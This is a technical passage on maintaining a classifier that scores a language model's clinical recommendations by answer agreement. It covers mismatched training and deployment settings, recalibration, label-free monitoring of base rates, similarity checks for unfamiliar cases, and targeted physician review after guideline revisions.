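Suppose a hospital trained its classifier on ten runs per patient, then switched to three to save money. Among patients for whom the model is equally likely to give either of two answers, a quarter would get a perfect agreement score. The classifier would treat their three matching runs the same as ten, although ten are much stronger evidence of consistency.

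Using fewer runs does less harm if the developer also trains the classifier on that smaller number, so the main risk is a mismatch between training and use. When Pedapati and colleagues used three answers per version of the prompt instead of five, the average AUROC on the question-answering sets fell only from 0.88 to 0.86, and the average calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.04.

The effects of changing the prompt are harder to predict. In the dental exam study, changing whether the explanation came before or after the answer greatly changed the classifier's AUROC but did not significantly change the language model's accuracy. A developer should treat a new prompt like a new model and rerun the labelled cases with it.

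### Remedies and what they require

| Remedy | What it requires | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh labelled sample | Expert answers for a random selection of current cases | Reveal any of the three changes |
| Recalibration | The same fresh labels | Correct the probabilities, but not the ranking |
| Monitoring the features | Stored features from training, no labels | Detect changes in how often each score occurs |
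| Refitting for each model | Expert answers that are still valid, and new runs | Learn what agreement means for a new model, prompt or temperature |
| Review of unfamiliar cases | A measure of similarity, and staff time | Keep the classifier away from cases unlike its training data |

A hospital that sends low-scoring recommendations to physicians gets new labels only for those recommendations. To learn how often the accepted ones are right, it also has to send physicians a random sample of them. With a sample of 50, an estimate of 58% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. That sample is large enough to detect a fall to 25%, but not to distinguish 58% from 50%. At the lung cancer study's rate of about $388 per review, the 50 reviews would cost $19,400.

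The number of labels needed for recalibration depends on how much has to be corrected. If only the base rate has changed, the hospital has to estimate just one constant. With 50 random cases and a true base rate of 34%, that estimate is uncertain enough that a corrected probability of 0.60 could really be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.73. With 200 cases, the range narrows to about 0.53 to 0.67. Xiao and colleagues instead fitted a flexible curve, using 5% of their trivia data. Their datasets had about 14,000 examples, so they used roughly 700 labels, nearly six times the number of patients in the lung cancer study.

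Recalibration with an increasing function keeps the outputs in the same order, so it cannot restore lost AUROC. After the guideline revision in the earlier example, it would correctly lower the probability for high-agreement outputs from 0.80 to 0.30. The hospital would stop accepting wrong recommendations, but it could accept almost no recommendations at all. To rank outputs well again, the classifier would need different features or a language model that follows the new guideline.

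Monitoring needs no labels, and under one assumption it can even estimate the base rate. If the threshold still accepts shares t and f of the correct and wrong outputs, then

$$\pi = \frac{\text{coverage} - f}{t - f}$$

With t = 0.8 and f = 0.3, a fall in coverage from 47% to 35.5% implies the base rate has fallen from 34% to 11%. With 100 patients a month, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for coverage and about 10 for the estimated base rate, so a change this large should become clear within a few months.

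The assumption fails when the link between agreement and correctness changes. In the guideline example, the model gives the same answers for the same patients before and after the revision, so the features stay the same and coverage stays at 40%. The formula therefore returns the old base rate of 44%, although the true rate has fallen to 24%. No statistic computed from the features alone could detect this drop, because only the correct answers have changed.

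Ding's data show that agreement can stay almost the same while high-agreement answers become less reliable. GPT-4.1 mini answered the same GPQA questions with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Mean agreement was 0.79 with the instruction and 0.80 without it, and 59% of the results had an agreement of at least 0.8 in both conditions. Of these high-agreement answers, 28% were wrong with the instruction and 39% without it. If someone deleted the instruction from a working system, a monitor that tracked only agreement would show almost no change.

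Monitoring can also raise false alarms. A new screening programme would greatly change the distribution of agreement, even if the classifier's probabilities remained accurate. A hospital should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to label a new sample, not as proof that the classifier has failed. It should also label a new sample after any known change, such as a new guideline edition, model version or prompt, even if the features look the same.

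For single unfamiliar cases, the method of Mbacke and colleagues offers a possible warning sign. It already measures how similar a new question is to its nearest labelled questions, using the cosine of the angle between their embeddings φ:

$$\text{sim}(q, q') = \frac{\phi(q)\cdot\phi(q')}{\lVert\phi(q)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(q')\rVert}$$

A hospital could send a case to a physician if its notes are not similar enough to those of the nearest labelled cases. To set the threshold, it could compute the same similarity for each labelled patient against the others and choose a value that 95% of them exceed. This check would not detect a revised guideline, because the notes of the patients it affects look just like earlier ones.

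Sending every unfamiliar case to a person can be wasteful. Kamath and colleagues point out that models often answer a good share of unfamiliar questions correctly, so a system that rejected them all would be too cautious. Sending these cases to a larger language model instead is not always safe. In a simulation by Ding, passing low-agreement questions from a cheaper model to GPT-4.1 was at most 36% accurate, compared with 40% for always using mini.

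Review can be more targeted after a guideline revision, because the changes are published. If the hospital stores the guideline as a decision tree, it can mark the revised branches and send every patient who might belong on one of them to a physician. The path the language model chose is not enough to identify these patients, since a model that follows the old guideline may never reach a newly added branch. The developer can then refit the classifier, using the physicians' answers for these patients as labels.
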